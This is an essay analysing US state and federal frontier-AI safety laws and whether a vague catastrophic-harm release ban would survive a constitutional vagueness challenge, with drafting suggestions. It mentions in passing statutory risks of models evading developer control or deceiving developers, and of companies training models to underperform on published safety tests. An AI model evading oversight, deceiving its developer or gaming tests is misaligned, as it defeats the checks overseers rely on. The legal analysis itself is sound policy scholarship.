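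Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Act uses the same definition and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's transparency and framework rules, so a company could pass while releasing a dangerous model under a weak framework. A common approach is emerging among the states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

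| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | publish and follow a framework; report incidents | the same, plus a registration statement | the same as New York, plus a yearly audit |
| Required state of mind | lack of reasonable care for several duties; none stated for the release ban | none stated, but misleading statements are exempt if reasonable and in good faith | same as SB 53 | same as SB 53 |
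| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Registration failures | not applicable | not applicable | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Enforcer | attorney general | attorney general | attorney general; the new office for registration | attorney general; the state emergency management agency for registration |

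None of these state texts makes it a crime to break a frontier safety duty. The RAISE Act and SB 315 also rule out private lawsuits for violations, although people can still sue under other laws.

### The federal drafts of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte's office published *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), announcing a proposal by Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The listed causes are helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, and "taking harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight". If that last phrase follows the draft closely, it reaches further than the four crimes in the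 state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definition largely matches the states'.

The penalties are much larger than California's. Broadband Breakfast reports a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a company that lacked a framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. In California, the same lapse would cost at most $1 million if a court counted it as one violation. Licensed auditors would check compliance every six months.

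According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the penalties for breaking the draft's main frontier provisions are civil. The US attorney general would seek them, and state attorneys general could do so in some circumstances. The provisions would expire after three years. Elsewhere, the draft would double the maximum criminal fine for mail and wire fraud, according to another law firm's analysis, McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Those existing crimes do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

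In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The proposal would revive SB 1047's approach at the federal level and override state AI laws.

Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above the same thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, so the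 company had a direct interest in limiting that power.

Anthropic's draft borrows its wording from SB 53, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Under that California law, an uncertain judgment about catastrophic risk may lead to a dispute over a missing report, but under Anthropic's draft it could take a product off the market, which may be why the company added the word "imminent".

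Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a competing House bill. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill as a possible first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by mid-November 2026. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety rules. The firm sees support in both parties, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government.

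### Words without definitions

Broadband Breakfast called the federal definition of catastrophic risk precise. That description fits the thresholds, which anyone can apply after a disaster, but it fits the words a developer has to apply beforehand less well. The state laws do not define "expert-level assistance", "cyberattack" or "evading the control", and they do not give a probability at which a risk becomes "material".

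"Expert-level assistance" is probably the hardest of these to apply. A model might answer a graduate student's question as well as a professor would, yet be useless to someone trying to build a weapon. The law does not specify whether one expert-level answer is enough or whether the model has to guide someone through most of the work. The exemption for public information requires another judgment, because a model may combine scattered published facts into a plan that nobody has published.

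New York's office could settle some of these questions through its rules. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services the much narrower power to designate federal reporting rules that a company may follow instead of the state's. Until a court interprets the words, each large developer in California will mostly define them through the thresholds in its own framework.

Little public evidence yet shows how companies apply the definition when deciding what to report. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, and its first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on the same day, so neither state has been able to enforce its law yet.

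## Would an open-ended catastrophic-harm clause survive a challenge?

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would very probably survive a vagueness challenge, and the catch-all in SB 1047 probably would have too. A looser clause could fail, especially if violating it carried a prison sentence. No court has ruled on these questions, so these predictions rest on the residual-clause cases and two antitrust decisions from 1913 and 1914 that Scalia cited in *Johnson*.

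Suppose a state enacts a looser clause: "No developer may release a frontier model that poses a serious risk of enabling a biological attack, a serious risk of disabling a power grid, or any other serious risk of catastrophic harm." The state defines none of these words, and at first the only penalty is a civil fine of up to $10 million.

### What a developer has to estimate

The Supreme Court struck down the clause in *Johnson* because judges did not know how to estimate a crime's risk or how much risk was enough, and they had no real event to examine.

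| | SB 53's closed definition | SB 1047's "comparable severity" item | Invented release ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must estimate | the chance that its model contributes, in one of the listed ways, to a single very large incident | the chance that its model causes or materially enables a grave harm missing from the list | the chance of any harm that a court might call catastrophic |
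| How large the harm must be | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | comparable to mass casualties or $500 million of damage | no figure |
| How likely it must be | "foreseeable and material" | "unreasonable", probably judged as in negligence cases | "serious" |
| What a court would examine | the developer's framework, reports and public statements | the model, its tests and the developer's precautions | the model and its tests |

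The word "material" in SB 53 is loose, but a developer rarely risks a penalty for misjudging it, because creating a catastrophic risk does not violate the Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the Act for this reason, and adds that a company could drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. The advocacy group preferred New York's original RAISE Act, which would have required reasonable safeguards. The criticism is fair on safety grounds, but SB 53's reliance on companies' own written rules also makes it hard to attack as vague, because a company can't easily claim that it didn't understand rules it wrote itself.

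A closed list can still contain unclear items. The blog post *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* gives an example from Michigan's HB 4668, whose list of critical risks includes a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". The item does not mention authorization, so a researcher who uses a model to test a system with its owner's permission might wonder whether the test counts. A court could settle this by interpreting the word "cyberattack".

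SB 1047's catch-all leaves more to judgment, and it would have helped decide whether a company could release a product. Techdirt's *SB 1047* criticized the "broad catch-all provision" in an early version. AEI's *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* called reasonableness standards "notoriously tricky to define". Both criticisms have some merit, but the final text gave the catch-all a scale of severity, and courts have applied reasonableness standards for generations.

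The invented clause has neither. Its two examples don't supply a scale, because a biological attack might sicken ten people or kill a million, and a power cut might last an hour or a month. Both examples are attacks on the public, so a court could use them to limit the kinds of harm the clause covers, but not to work out how much harm is catastrophic.

### The price of a harvester in an imaginary world

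A developer deciding whether to release a model has to predict how strangers will use it. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, raised this objection to the RAISE Act as the New York legislature first passed it in June 2025, when it still banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, a post on the industry-backed blog Disruptive Competition Project, he argued that the dangers of a general-purpose model depend on how it is later used, and are "largely speculative, diffuse, and unmeasurable" when the developer has to assess them. A developer who gives a model away for others to run may have no contact with its users.

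Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* similarly objected that an early version of the California bill would make developers "imagine every conceivable negative outcome". That version required developers to affirm that a model would not come close to having a hazardous capability. Brookings accused the bill's opponents of misrepresenting how sure developers had to be that a model was safe. The final text barred release only if the risk was unreasonable.

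Ebers was criticizing policy and made no constitutional claim, but a lawyer challenging a release ban could build one from his description by comparing the developer's forecast with the "ordinary case" in *Johnson*. Scalia noted there that when judges estimated the danger of statutory rape, some concentrated on offenders much older than the victim, while others allowed for couples close in age. Someone estimating the danger of a model similarly has to picture its users. Nearly all of them want help with homework, code or letters, and the estimate depends on how many would-be attackers the forecaster assumes, how skilled they are, and what they could have done without the model.

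The harm is also remote from the release of a model because it depends on what other people later decide to do. Justice Thomas thought the danger from Johnson's possession of a shotgun too remote for the same reason, and he contrasted it with fleeing from the police in a car, which provokes a confrontation by itself. On that reasoning, releasing a model is more like possessing the shotgun. But Thomas was interpreting one statute, and a legislature can choose to cover risks that depend on misuse, as laws on selling explosives do.

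The challenger's best precedent is *International Harvester Co. of America v. Kentucky* (1914), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reversed convictions from three Kentucky counties that had fined the company for fixing farm machinery prices. Kentucky's highest court had combined several state laws into one rule, which let businesses agree on a price unless it was above or below the "real value" of the goods. The court defined real value as "the market value under fair competition, and under normal market conditions".

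International Harvester's prices had risen by 10 to 15 per cent since 1902. Its witnesses testified that materials had gone up by 20 to 25 per cent and labour by 27.5 per cent. The state answered that the company could not rely on the price of materials, because the combination had let it buy them more cheaply through a subsidiary. To know whether it was breaking the law, the company therefore had to work out what its machines would have sold for if the combination had never existed and nothing else unusual had affected prices, while still counting some of the savings the combination had produced.

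Justice Holmes wrote that nobody could "think away the principal facts of the case" and state the price "in an imaginary world". He called this "a problem that no human ingenuity could solve". He thought it went beyond the usual uncertainty of a jury trial because even an expert businessman could not know which influences to include or how strong they were. In *Collins v. Kentucky* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court treated another prosecution under the same Kentucky laws as raising the same question.

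No court has compared the harvester case with an AI law, but SB 1047's catch-all had a similar problem. Kentucky's rule required the company to imagine a market without its own combination. To decide whether a model "materially enables" a harm, a court has to estimate how far the attacker would have got using textbooks, search engines and rival models instead. A release ban with this wording requires the developer to make the same estimate, and the answer may change whenever a competitor releases a new model.

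### Turpentine, and the state's answer

Holmes had also written the opinion the state would rely on, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nash v. United States* (1913). Prosecutors had charged officers of the American Naval Stores Company, which traded turpentine and rosin from Savannah, with conspiring to restrain and monopolize the trade under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The alleged methods included selling far below cost, issuing fraudulent warehouse receipts and trying to bribe competitors' employees.

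The Court had recently read the Sherman Act to cover only agreements that restricted competition "unduly". The officers objected that a man could make an honest judgment and still go to prison because a less competent jury disagreed. Holmes answered that the criminal law often works this way. A death may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous the act was "by common experience in the circumstances known to the actor". Someone who drives furiously into a crowd may be guilty of murder even if he expected nobody to die. The Court reversed the officers' convictions because of a faulty jury instruction but upheld the criminal part of the Act.

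A state would argue that releasing a model is much closer to driving into a crowd than to pricing a harvester in an imaginary market, because the model exists and the developer has tested it and kept the results. In *Johnson*, a judge had to give one answer for everyone convicted of attempted burglary, whatever each of them had done. A court applying a release ban would look at one company's release of one model, so two companies with equally powerful models could get different verdicts if only one had checked that its safeguards worked. Scalia's exception for "real-world conduct" covers this kind of case, and all nine justices in *Davis* accepted a risk standard that a jury applies to what the defendant did.

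A forecast of what a model's users will do also differs from Kentucky's "real value", because it can later be compared with what they did, while nobody could ever have observed the price of a harvester in a market without the combination. The word "enables" introduces a counterfactual, but courts deal with those regularly. A jury in a medical case, for example, may have to decide whether a patient would have lived if the doctor had spotted the tumour in March.

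Some of Holmes's reasons for *Nash* don't fit AI well, though. In the harvester case he wrote that antitrust defendants could estimate what was undue because conditions were "as permanent as anything human", and because precedents and familiar practice made it "comparatively easy for common sense to keep to what is safe". Frontier developers have few precedents, and their product changes every few months. Jurors know from common experience what happens when a car hits a crowd, but no one can learn that way how often a model that answers virology questions well will lead to an epidemic.

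Test results help less than the state would claim. Suppose 12 of 40 novices complete a difficult laboratory step with the model's help, and only 3 of 40 manage it without. Those results are facts, but to get from them to the chance of an attack, an expert has to estimate how many people want to carry one out, how many could obtain the materials, and how many the police would catch. These factors may matter more than the one the test measures.

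A law can be too vague even when courts apply it to real conduct. The grocer in *L. Cohen Grocery* sold sugar at a known price, and the Court still struck down the ban on "unjust" prices. The state would need to show that "serious risk of catastrophic harm" is more like "undue" restraint of trade, which had a common-law background, than like an "unjust" price. It has an argument, because experts can discuss the chance of a harm and its size, whereas each judge had a different theory of what made a price just.

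The challenger's argument would invalidate too much. An engineer who designs a dam and a company that launches a drug both have to predict rare failures, partly from other people's behaviour, and the law still holds them to reasonable care. If a duty were void whenever it depended on a forecast, much of safety law would be void too, a result the Court disclaimed in *Johnson*.

A state might also argue that a developer who is unsure can simply not release the model. Holmes rejected a similar argument in a case about harvesters, writing that "if business is to go on", people must combine and must sell their goods. Developers must release models to stay in business, so a court following Holmes would give this argument little weight.

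### A hypothetical: one model, two estimates

A hypothetical company wants to release a finished model. The only danger its testers have found is that the model gives unusually good advice on sabotaging railways. They think a single campaign could destroy $500 million of track, trains and freight while injuring very few people. The company hires two experts to estimate the chance that releasing the model will lead to such a campaign. Alvarez puts it at 1 in 1,000 and Burke at 1 in 100,000. Multiplied by $500 million, these estimates give expected losses of $500,000 and $5,000.

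Under SB 53, the company doesn't have to choose between them. The damage is half the $1 billion threshold, too few people are injured, and advice on sabotaging railways isn't one of the listed causes, so this danger is not a catastrophic risk under the Act, however likely it is.

Suppose instead that the model could carry out a cyberattack on its own, causing $1.2 billion of damage. The company would have to consider whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an attack was "material". In practice it would apply the thresholds in its own framework. The state could penalize it for ignoring those thresholds, but not simply for trusting the wrong expert.

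Railway sabotage is not among the harms listed in SB 1047, so only the catch-all could cover it. The severity is easy to judge, because $500 million is the figure the bill used for two of the listed harms. Whether the risk is unreasonable is harder to judge. Suppose a filter would cost $50,000 in engineering and lost sales and would stop nine attempts in ten. It would prevent $450,000 of expected damage on Alvarez's estimate but only $4,500 on Burke's, so a careful company would install it if it accepted Alvarez's estimate and might not if it accepted Burke's.

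A company that can't tell which expert is right can install the filter and be reasonably safe on either view. On Alvarez's estimate, the remaining risk would be 1 in 10,000, for an expected loss of $50,000. If the next safeguard cost $2 million, the company could argue that leaving that risk was reasonable. Courts seldom apply this arithmetic literally, and a jury would be less receptive to it if the harm were deaths instead of damaged track. Still, the company knows what the experts disagree about, and better evidence would help it decide who is right.

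The invented clause leaves the company worse off, even if Burke changes his mind and agrees with Alvarez. The company can't look up whether a 1-in-1,000 chance is "serious". An airline with that chance of losing each flight would have to close, but the same chance of rain wouldn't lead anyone to carry an umbrella. The company also can't look up whether $500 million of damage is "catastrophic". The California legislature used that figure in 2024 and $1 billion in 2025. The filter may not help either, since the clause doesn't mention care or cost.

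| | If Alvarez is right (1 in 1,000) | If Burke is right (1 in 100,000) | What the company still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | not a catastrophic risk | not a catastrophic risk | nothing that matters here |
| SB 1047 | install the filter, then release | release, perhaps without the filter | which expert is right |
| Invented ban | unclear | probably free to release | which expert is right, what "serious" means, and whether $500 million is catastrophic |

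In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit objected to "materially detrimental" for much the same reason.

The two experts might agree on every fact and still give estimates a hundred times apart, because they counted different things. Suppose both believe that the company's own monitored service carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a sabotage campaign each year, and that stolen and modified copies would raise the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000. Burke reports the risk from the service alone in its first year, which is 1 in 100,000. Alvarez includes the copies and counts ten years, which comes to about 1 in 1,000.

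This is probably the most dangerous argument against the invented clause. In *Johnson*, Scalia gave the most weight to disagreement about what to count, which he thought went "well beyond disputes over matters of degree". The state can't answer this argument with test results. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* settled part of the disagreement, because its release ban also covered modified copies, which it called derivatives. It did not set a period of years, so Alvarez and Burke could still have argued about that. A court could fill one such gap by interpretation more easily than several.

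### If the penalty is prison

If the state replaced the fine with up to five years in prison for executives who approve a release, it would lose most of the leniency that *Hoffman Estates* allows for civil penalties, even if the clause's wording stayed the same. The rule of lenity would also favour the executives.

A prison term alone would not void the clause. The officers in *Nash* faced prison too, and Holmes noted that in a homicide case a person could be put to death for misjudging a matter of degree. Many states make it a crime to recklessly create a substantial risk of death or serious injury. A prosecutor would argue that the release ban covers the same crime on a larger scale.

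The comparison depends on the word "recklessly". If the clause instead punished anyone who released a model that turned out to pose a serious risk, an executive who honestly relied on Burke could go to prison because a jury later believed Alvarez. Jurors who had just heard about a disaster would probably find Alvarez easier to believe. Without "recklessly", the clause would probably fail a vagueness challenge.

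If prosecutors had to prove that the executive knew the risk was serious and ignored it, an executive who trusted Burke in good faith would not be convicted, though one who hid Alvarez's report from the board might be. This requirement would make the expert disagreement much less dangerous for honest people, and it follows Holmes's formula of judging the danger by what the person knew.

An executive still could not tell from a recklessness requirement whether a 1 in 1,000 risk is serious, just as a knowledge requirement could not fix the similarity test in *McFadden* if that test was too vague. A criminal ban that required recklessness but did not define catastrophic harm would remain doubtful. It would look strongest in a case where the risk was enormous by any measure.

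If the clause carried a civil fine and left catastrophic harm undefined, the outcome would be harder to predict. The lenient test and Scalia's exception both favour the state, while *L. Cohen Grocery* and *NetChoice* favour the developer. The Ninth Circuit objected to similarly loose wording in a law with only civil penalties, so the clause would be at more risk there than in a court that applied *Hoffman Estates* as written.

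### Expert companies and free speech

A state would point out that frontier developers are unusually well-informed defendants, because they employ the people who design the tests and know more about their models than any regulator. Such industry knowledge helped the government in *TCP Specialists*.

Expertise helps only when the question has a knowable answer. International Harvester was an expert in the price of harvesters, yet Holmes held that the pricing problem would defeat "the acutest commercial mind". If two leading specialists, Alvarez and Burke, give estimates that differ by a factor of 100, hiring a third is unlikely to settle the matter. Ebers similarly argues against compulsory audits because outside auditors would have as much trouble as developers in detecting critical harm in advance.

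A developer's own publications could weaken its vagueness challenge more than its expertise does. If a company has announced that it will not release a model with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing mass deaths, it will struggle to persuade a judge that it cannot understand "serious risk". The state could then cite that threshold as something like an industry practice, although one company's threshold is weak evidence of what the law requires of its competitors.

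A free-speech claim could push a court towards the stricter test. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, studied the legal challenges that restrictions on releasing AI models might face. They think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the trillions of learned numbers that make up the finished system. They compare weights with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They report that a federal appeals court declined to treat object code as protected expression in a dispute over an encryption program called Snuffle. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could consider it, so the question is unsettled.

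If Mark and Scher are right about weights, a company that wants to publish a model for anyone to download would have a weak speech claim against the release ban, and a company that sells access through its own website would have a somewhat better one. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech, and they note that the First Amendment also protects listeners. A ban on releasing the model keeps its users from producing lawful text with it, and a vague ban may lead the company to hold back models that the law would have allowed, which is the self-censorship Marshall feared in *Grayned*.

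A state would reply that the ban targets what the model can do, not any idea it expresses. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a system of government approval before release if it has enough procedural safeguards. They call the due process concerns "negligible", but the concerns they discuss are fundamental rights and the hearing a company should get before it loses a licence. Vagueness is a separate objection, and they write that specificity will determine whether courts leave these policies in place. A free speech argument seems more likely to strengthen a vagueness claim against a release ban than to win the case by itself.

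### Suing before anyone enforces the clause

A developer could challenge the invented clause on its face as soon as the governor signs it. The state would respond with an easy case, such as a company that releases a model with no safeguards after its own tests show that the model reliably guides beginners through making a pandemic virus. That model would clearly pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm, so the example would defeat the challenge if the court followed the all-applications rule from *Hoffman Estates*.

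Under *Johnson*, one clear example of a prohibited release would not save the clause. The developer would argue that the Food Control Act was struck down even though it clearly covered charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar, and that disputed models fall between the clearly harmless and the clearly catastrophic. The state could answer that a catastrophic release is a less extreme example than the sugar, because the law exists to prevent such releases. It could also argue that *Johnson* struck down a clause that courts had struggled to apply for nine years, while nobody has yet tried to apply this one. A judge may therefore prefer to see how courts apply the clause before striking it down.

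A facial vagueness challenge to SB 53 would be even harder. Most of its duties are to publish, report and tell the truth, and a developer can perform nearly all of them without deciding whether any particular risk is catastrophic. The duty most open to challenge is the one to report a model that deceives its developer, but a company unsure whether an episode qualifies can report it anyway.

For the release ban, an as-applied challenge would give the developer better facts. The railway company could go to court with a finished model, two expert reports and a written request for advice that the attorney general had failed to answer. xAI lacked that kind of evidence in its suit over training data, and the judge held that against it. The evidence would show that the company faced a real decision that the text of the law did not settle. But the state could reply that the two experts' numerical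 estimates of the danger are some evidence that a court can estimate it too. The company would also have to disclose publicly that one of its own experts sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that releasing the model will lead to $500 million of damage.

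## How can drafters reduce the risk?

A drafter can make the hypothetical release ban much clearer, mainly by replacing "serious" and "catastrophic" with criteria a developer can measure or look up. Each change has a drawback, usually that the law misses some dangers or needs more frequent updates.

### Testing the model that exists

The release ban makes a developer imagine its model's users, much as judges in *Johnson* had to imagine a crime. A drafter can base the ban on a test result instead:

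> A developer may not release a model if, in the Schedule A test, at least 30 of 100 novices complete the laboratory steps with the model's help, and at least twice as many complete them with its help as without it.

Suppose 12 of 40 novices succeed with a model's help and 3 of 40 succeed without it. The model would fail this test, and its developer could tell. The result doesn't show how likely an attack is, but nobody enforcing the ban needs to know that, because the legislature has already decided that this much help is too much.

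The minimum of 30 is included because the comparison alone would be unreliable. If four novices in 100 succeeded with the model and two in 100 without it, the ratio would be two, but the difference could easily be due to luck.

*Changing the Vocabulary of the Vagueness Doctrine*, a law review article about criminal statutes, supports this approach. It argues that two principles explain courts' vagueness rulings better than the usual language does, one of which is that all crime must be based on conduct. Releasing a model after it has failed a test is conduct, while "posing a serious risk" is closer to a description of the model. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Ariel Fox Johnson (2026), a lawyer who filed a brief supporting California's children's code, similarly recommends that rules for children's apps address product features. She also advises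 legislators to define terms such as "best interests of children" clearly or avoid them, and notes that Vermont, South Carolina and Nebraska have already tightened their wording.

A ban that depends on test results needs a duty to run the tests, or a company could stay within the law by not testing. A company might also train its model to do badly on a published test without making the model any safer. The state could publish the method and keep the exact questions secret, although developers would then have less warning of what the test covers.

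Drafters can also base rules on facts about how people use the model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought that rules should depend on where people use an AI system, such as in high-risk settings. A rule could require a developer to end a customer's access within 24 hours of learning that the customer is using the model to plan an attack on a power grid. This works for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but it does little about a model that anyone can download, because the developer may never learn who has it.

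### Numbers that people can check

A drafter can borrow thresholds for the size of a catastrophe, 50 people and $1 billion, from the California, New York and Illinois laws. Alvarez and Burke, the experts in the railway example, disagreed because they counted different copies of the model over different periods. Adding "including harm from copies that others have stolen or modified, within five years of release" would settle both points.

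Any numerical threshold treats some nearly identical cases differently. The definition covers an incident with 51 victims but not one with 50. The real value of a $1 billion threshold also shrinks each year unless the statute adjusts it for inflation. Most legislatures accept such drawbacks in tax law and speed limits, and they seem acceptable here.

A numerical threshold doesn't help a company that can't find out whether it has crossed it. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives an example from SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Many companies adapt models that others have published. Alibaba did not disclose how much computing power it used to train Qwen, so a company that adapts Qwen may not know whether the total has passed the threshold.

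Curl, who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology law, also thinks the threshold could cover the wrong companies. If Airbnb adapted Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. A company could also train a huge model, use it to train a smaller one with nearly the same abilities, and release only the smaller one, which took far less computing power.

A limit such as "a risk greater than 1 in 10,000" has the same problem, because nobody could measure the risk to find out whether Alvarez or Burke was right. Drafters do better to set numerical limits on the size of a harm and on test results than on the chance of a disaster.

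### Open and closed lists

By convention, legislative drafters use "means" to show that a list is complete and "includes" to show that it is not. The Alabama Legislature's *Drafting Style Manual* recommends "means" for a comprehensive definition and "includes, but is not limited to" for one that adds to a word's common usage. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers help draft federal bills, lists the use of "means" and "includes" as one of three important conventions. A definition that begins "'catastrophic harm' means" closes the list. If it uses "includes" instead, the term covers the listed examples and keeps its ordinary meaning, which is unclear.

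The Alabama manual also warns drafters not to put words in the last item of a list that qualify all the items. The invented clause comes close to doing this because its closing phrase, "any other serious risk of catastrophic harm", suggests that the biological attack and the grid failure must be catastrophic too, but a reader can't be sure. Drafters can remove the doubt by stating the required size of the harm in the opening words, as in "a harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people and results from any of the following".

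If a legislature wants to end a list with an open-ended item, the listed examples should be alike, because the mix of burglary, extortion and explosives in *Johnson* gave judges little guidance. The list could read "a biological weapon, a chemical weapon, a radiological weapon, or any other weapon that can kill more than 50 people in a single use". A reader can tell that this list covers a large bomb but not a blackout.

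Limiting a catch-all to harms like the listed examples also has a drawback. The more the examples resemble one another, the less the catch-all adds. For example, a catch-all at the end of a list of weapons won't cover a model that shuts down hospitals' computers. The drafter can write a second list for attacks on infrastructure, but a harm unlike anything on either list would still not be covered.

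### What the developer has to know

California's "reason to know" wording failed in *NetChoice* because nobody could tell which harms counted. A knowledge requirement works better when it concerns a definite fact. "A developer may not release a model that it knows is seriously dangerous" has the same fault as the California wording, but drafters can avoid it by writing "a model that it knows has failed the test in Schedule A." A state could then prove a violation with an email reporting the score. An executive who honestly relied on Burke's low estimate would be in no danger, because the rule doesn't depend on anyone's estimate.

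California Globe's *Drafting Criminal or Penal Statutes* advises drafters to describe clearly who the offender is and what behaviour the law prohibits. Describing the offender is harder when it is a large company, because a tester may know something that the chief executive doesn't. The statute could treat a company as knowing whatever the people in charge of its safety tests know.

Requiring knowledge makes violations harder to prove and lets careless companies escape liability. A developer that mislabels its test results and releases the wrong version of a model hasn't knowingly released a dangerous one. The legislature could make skipping the tests or keeping poor records of them a separate violation with a smaller fine.

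### A report before a fine

A statute can treat harms that nobody has listed differently from those it names. The developer's only automatic duty would be to report, and it could owe a penalty only after a warning:

> A developer whose testing shows that a model could help cause catastrophic harm in a way not listed in this section shall send the results to the office within 15 days. The office may then order the developer in writing to take a specific measure. The developer owes a penalty only if it does not comply within 30 days.

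A developer that isn't sure whether a result qualifies can send it in, just as a manufacturer can report a doubtful product to the CPSC. By the time it faces a fine, it has a letter naming the danger and the measure it must take. The order in that letter has to be specific, because the FTC lost the *LabMD* case after ordering a laboratory to make its data security reasonable without saying how. The statute also has to give the office a standard to apply, since an official's answer did not save the wage law in *Connally*. The definition of catastrophic harm supplies part of that standard.

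The drawback is that the first developer to release a model with a new kind of danger pays nothing under this provision, even if people die. Victims might still be able to sue under other laws. The 30 days are also useless if the developer has published the model for download, because no order can recall the copies. A drafter could require those developers to report before release.

Reporting duties can also raise free-speech objections. In 2024, in an earlier round of the children's code case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that businesses write impact assessments, because it made them give opinions about which online content might harm children. The judges added that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks potentially created by their services" might not be a problem. A duty to report test results is therefore safer than a duty to give a written opinion on whether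 a model is good for society.

### Answers from the state

*Hoffman Estates* allows more vagueness in a law if a business can ask officials what it means. Curl wants California officials to settle the unclear terms in the state's AI laws before they take effect. Otherwise, he expects companies to guess what the terms mean and courts to issue conflicting rulings for years.

Guidance protects a company only if the state has to stand by it, as the FCC's change of policy on swearing showed. The statute could provide: "A developer that follows the office's published guidance, or a written opinion that the office has given it, does not violate this section by doing so, even if the office later changes its view." A deadline would help the railway company in the earlier example, whose letter to the attorney general went unanswered. After 45 days without a reply, the office could lose the power to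 penalize the conduct the company described until it answers. Because the office's delay would then permit that conduct, the legislature might withhold the protection from any model that has failed a test.

A safe harbour goes further than an opinion because it tells every developer that certain steps are enough, for example a filter that blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in a standard set. Companies will then aim for 99 and stop. An open standard has the same problem. A California chatbot law, SB 243, requires "reasonable measures" to keep sexual content out of conversations with minors. Curl expects judges to decide what is reasonable by looking at what most companies do, so a company has little reason to do more. He would rather have the responsible agency publish acceptable error rates, although it might have to hire technologists to choose them.

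The rates would also need revising. For a different law, on labelling AI-generated images, Curl suggests that officials review the available techniques periodically and give developers perhaps 12 to 18 months to adopt new ones, though frontier companies may release several models in that time.

### Adding harms later

When officials discover a new danger, they can add it to the list instead of stretching a catch-all to cover it:

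> The office may add a test to this section by rule, after publishing its evidence and inviting public comment. A new test applies only to models that developers release more than 90 days after the office publishes the rule.

The last sentence lets a company keep selling an old model after the rule takes effect. The Alabama manual observes that courts presume a bill will operate prospectively, meaning only on later events. That presumption might not settle whether continued sales of an old model count as something new. A legislature that wants to cover old models should state that too, and give developers time to withdraw or fix them.

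Some scholars would object to letting an office make this choice. Binder and Fissell (2019), in *A Political Interpretation of Vagueness Doctrine*, argue that the doctrine largely reserves decisions about what to criminalize for legislatures, which are unlikely to outlaw conduct they see as both harmless and widespread. Even a clear agency rule could bypass that protection. Their argument concerns crimes, so a legislature could let the office add tests that lead to civil penalties and limit any prison terms to harms listed in the statute.

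Legislators may not want to give up even that much. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature removed that power in response to industry opposition and asked the Department of Technology for annual recommendations instead. Public rulemaking is also slow, and a model can be released and retired before an office finishes reading the comments.

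### When one part falls

If a court finds a catch-all vague, it must also decide how much of the rest of the statute to invalidate. The litigation over California's children's code shows how badly this can go for a legislature.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code gave businesses 90 days to fix a violation after the attorney general accused them of it. Nobody claimed that this notice-and-cure provision was unconstitutional. But its text referred to the code's impact assessments, so when the Ninth Circuit blocked the assessments in 2024, the provision no longer made grammatical sense and the court blocked it too. In his blog post *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, Goldman (2024) noted that the court also blocked many other provisions because they were linked to the assessments.

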